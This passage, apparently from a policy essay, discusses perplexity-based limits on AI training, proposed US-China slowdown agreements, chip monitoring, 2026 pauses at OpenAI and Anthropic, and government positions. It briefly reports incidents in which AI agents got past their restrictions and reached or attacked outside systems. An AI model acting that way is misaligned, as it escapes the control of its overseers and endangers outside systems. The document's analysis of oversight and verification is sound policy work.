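Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 80, their log-perplexities, which are averages per piece, are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test and way of dividing text when it published a value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might have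 to measure predictions per byte instead, which would remove the effect of piece size.

Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable error if that minimum were 0.60, but 15% if it were 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, and also that comparisons are difficult and that perplexity doesn't capture some gains.

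Pachocki's limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look weak, whereas on most tests they want them to look strong. A company could, for example, choose test text unlike the data it trained on. Embedded evaluators could prevent this by choosing the text themselves. Perplexity would then be useful for deciding when to stop and examine a model, though it could not replace direct tests of dangerous abilities.

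### Two plans that include China

The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios). Its *AI 2040* describes how this might happen, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes a scenario in which the US and China reach a deal in 2029 and pause the development of new models, while people continue to use existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium. Until 2035 the consortium lets AI improve only to the level of top human experts, and it then holds that limit until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest AI reliably. From 2040 it relaxes the limit and allows superintelligence. Even under this plan, AI replaces about 85% of human labour by 2035.

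To make cheating harder, companies would publish everything except their models' parameters. Dozens of them around the world would catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that recalls nuclear deterrence and implies that each side could destroy the other's computing. Semafor's *View* found the plan more favourable to growth than its critics claim, but compared its picture of world leaders setting aside self-interest to a fairy tale.

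Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people could develop it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

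The coalition would track chips from the factory onwards and inspect how people used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen would pass the lower threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the upper one, so a small secret group could not quickly train a very large model. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient, the group could achieve as much in those two years as 10²⁵ operations do with today's algorithms. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

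The authors admit that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, create some risk of authoritarian rule and sacrifice the American lead. Losing the lead may be hard to avoid. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Amodei, by contrast, hopes for coordination that preserves the American lead. Such a deal would be easier for Washington to accept but would give China less reason to sign.

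Several people who wrote *AI 2040* have since suggested starting with domestic rules and seeking an international deal afterwards. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. If so, a Chinese company that mainly copies could catch up but would struggle to move ahead. This answers part of the objection about rivals, but how much Chinese companies depend on copying is disputed.

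### What happened when companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. The pauses in the summer and September followed incidents in which AI agents got past their restrictions and reached or attacked outside systems. According to La Nación, Anthropic's delay in November did not follow an incident.

| Company | Period | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks in August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release |
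| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments |
| OpenAI | From late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
| Anthropic | November to at least January | Pretraining of its next frontier model |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The details of the summer pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from Axios and from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the September pause.

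None of these was a complete halt. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within a week of restarting its largest run, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, after the September pause. Anthropic's latest measures go further because they also suspend the general release of new frontier models until the company gets better at detecting misuse. La Nación reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security.

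Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases do not show that Google gained from its rivals' pauses, because companies usually start work on a model months before releasing it. The effect of Anthropic's delay will be visible only when its next model comes out. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China, by Amodei's estimate, but it may be half of one American company's lead over another. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial".

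The pauses are poor evidence that competitors would keep an agreement for years, because each company chose its own limits and could end them whenever it liked. In a passage from its share sale prospectus that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Neither investors nor rivals therefore have a promise from Anthropic that it will slow down.

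### Where governments stand

President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about advanced AI, Axios reported. These give them a way to talk during a crisis and perhaps to negotiate later, but they don't limit any training run.

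On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could help verify a limit if the companies agreed on one.

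Democrats won control of the next Congress in November's midterm elections, and The Straits Times reports that some lawmakers want a Senate committee for AI policy. But Trump opposes broad restrictions, and Congress can override his veto only with two thirds of both chambers. So a law like Amodei's probably needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

States can act without waiting for Congress. According to Asianet Newsable, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. A lawsuit can make a company more careful, but it can't bind Chinese developers.

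### What a checked agreement would solve

An agreement with inspections in both the United States and China would answer much of the objection about rivals, since neither country would fall behind the other by complying. Other countries would also have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Inspectors would also have to find cheating quickly. Suppose everyone else pauses while a secret project doubles its capability every year. If inspectors find the project after three months, it is 19% ahead. If AI-led research has cut the doubling time to three months, the project is already twice as capable as everyone else when they find it. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if countries made it before AI could improve itself quickly.

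The overhang is easier to manage. A coalition that tracks chips knows roughly how much unused computing has built up, and it can raise the limit in steps. For example, it could release an eightfold overhang by doubling the limit once a year for three years. Belrose doubts that politicians would follow such a schedule, and a treaty's collapse would release the whole overhang at once.

Inspections would work less well against better algorithms, because a researcher can develop one without a large data centre. Limits based on capability or perplexity would apply to an improved algorithm only after a company had built a model with it. A ban on research could take effect earlier, but enforcing it would mean monitoring what scientists study and discuss.

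Inspecting data centres cannot ensure that the inspectors will give up their powers. If the limits last until companies meet a safety condition, whoever judges whether they have met it could keep the limits in place indefinitely. Governments could require a fresh vote to renew the limits and let courts review the inspectors' decisions. These protections would be weakest in countries without free elections or independent courts, such as China, whose participation is essential to the plan.
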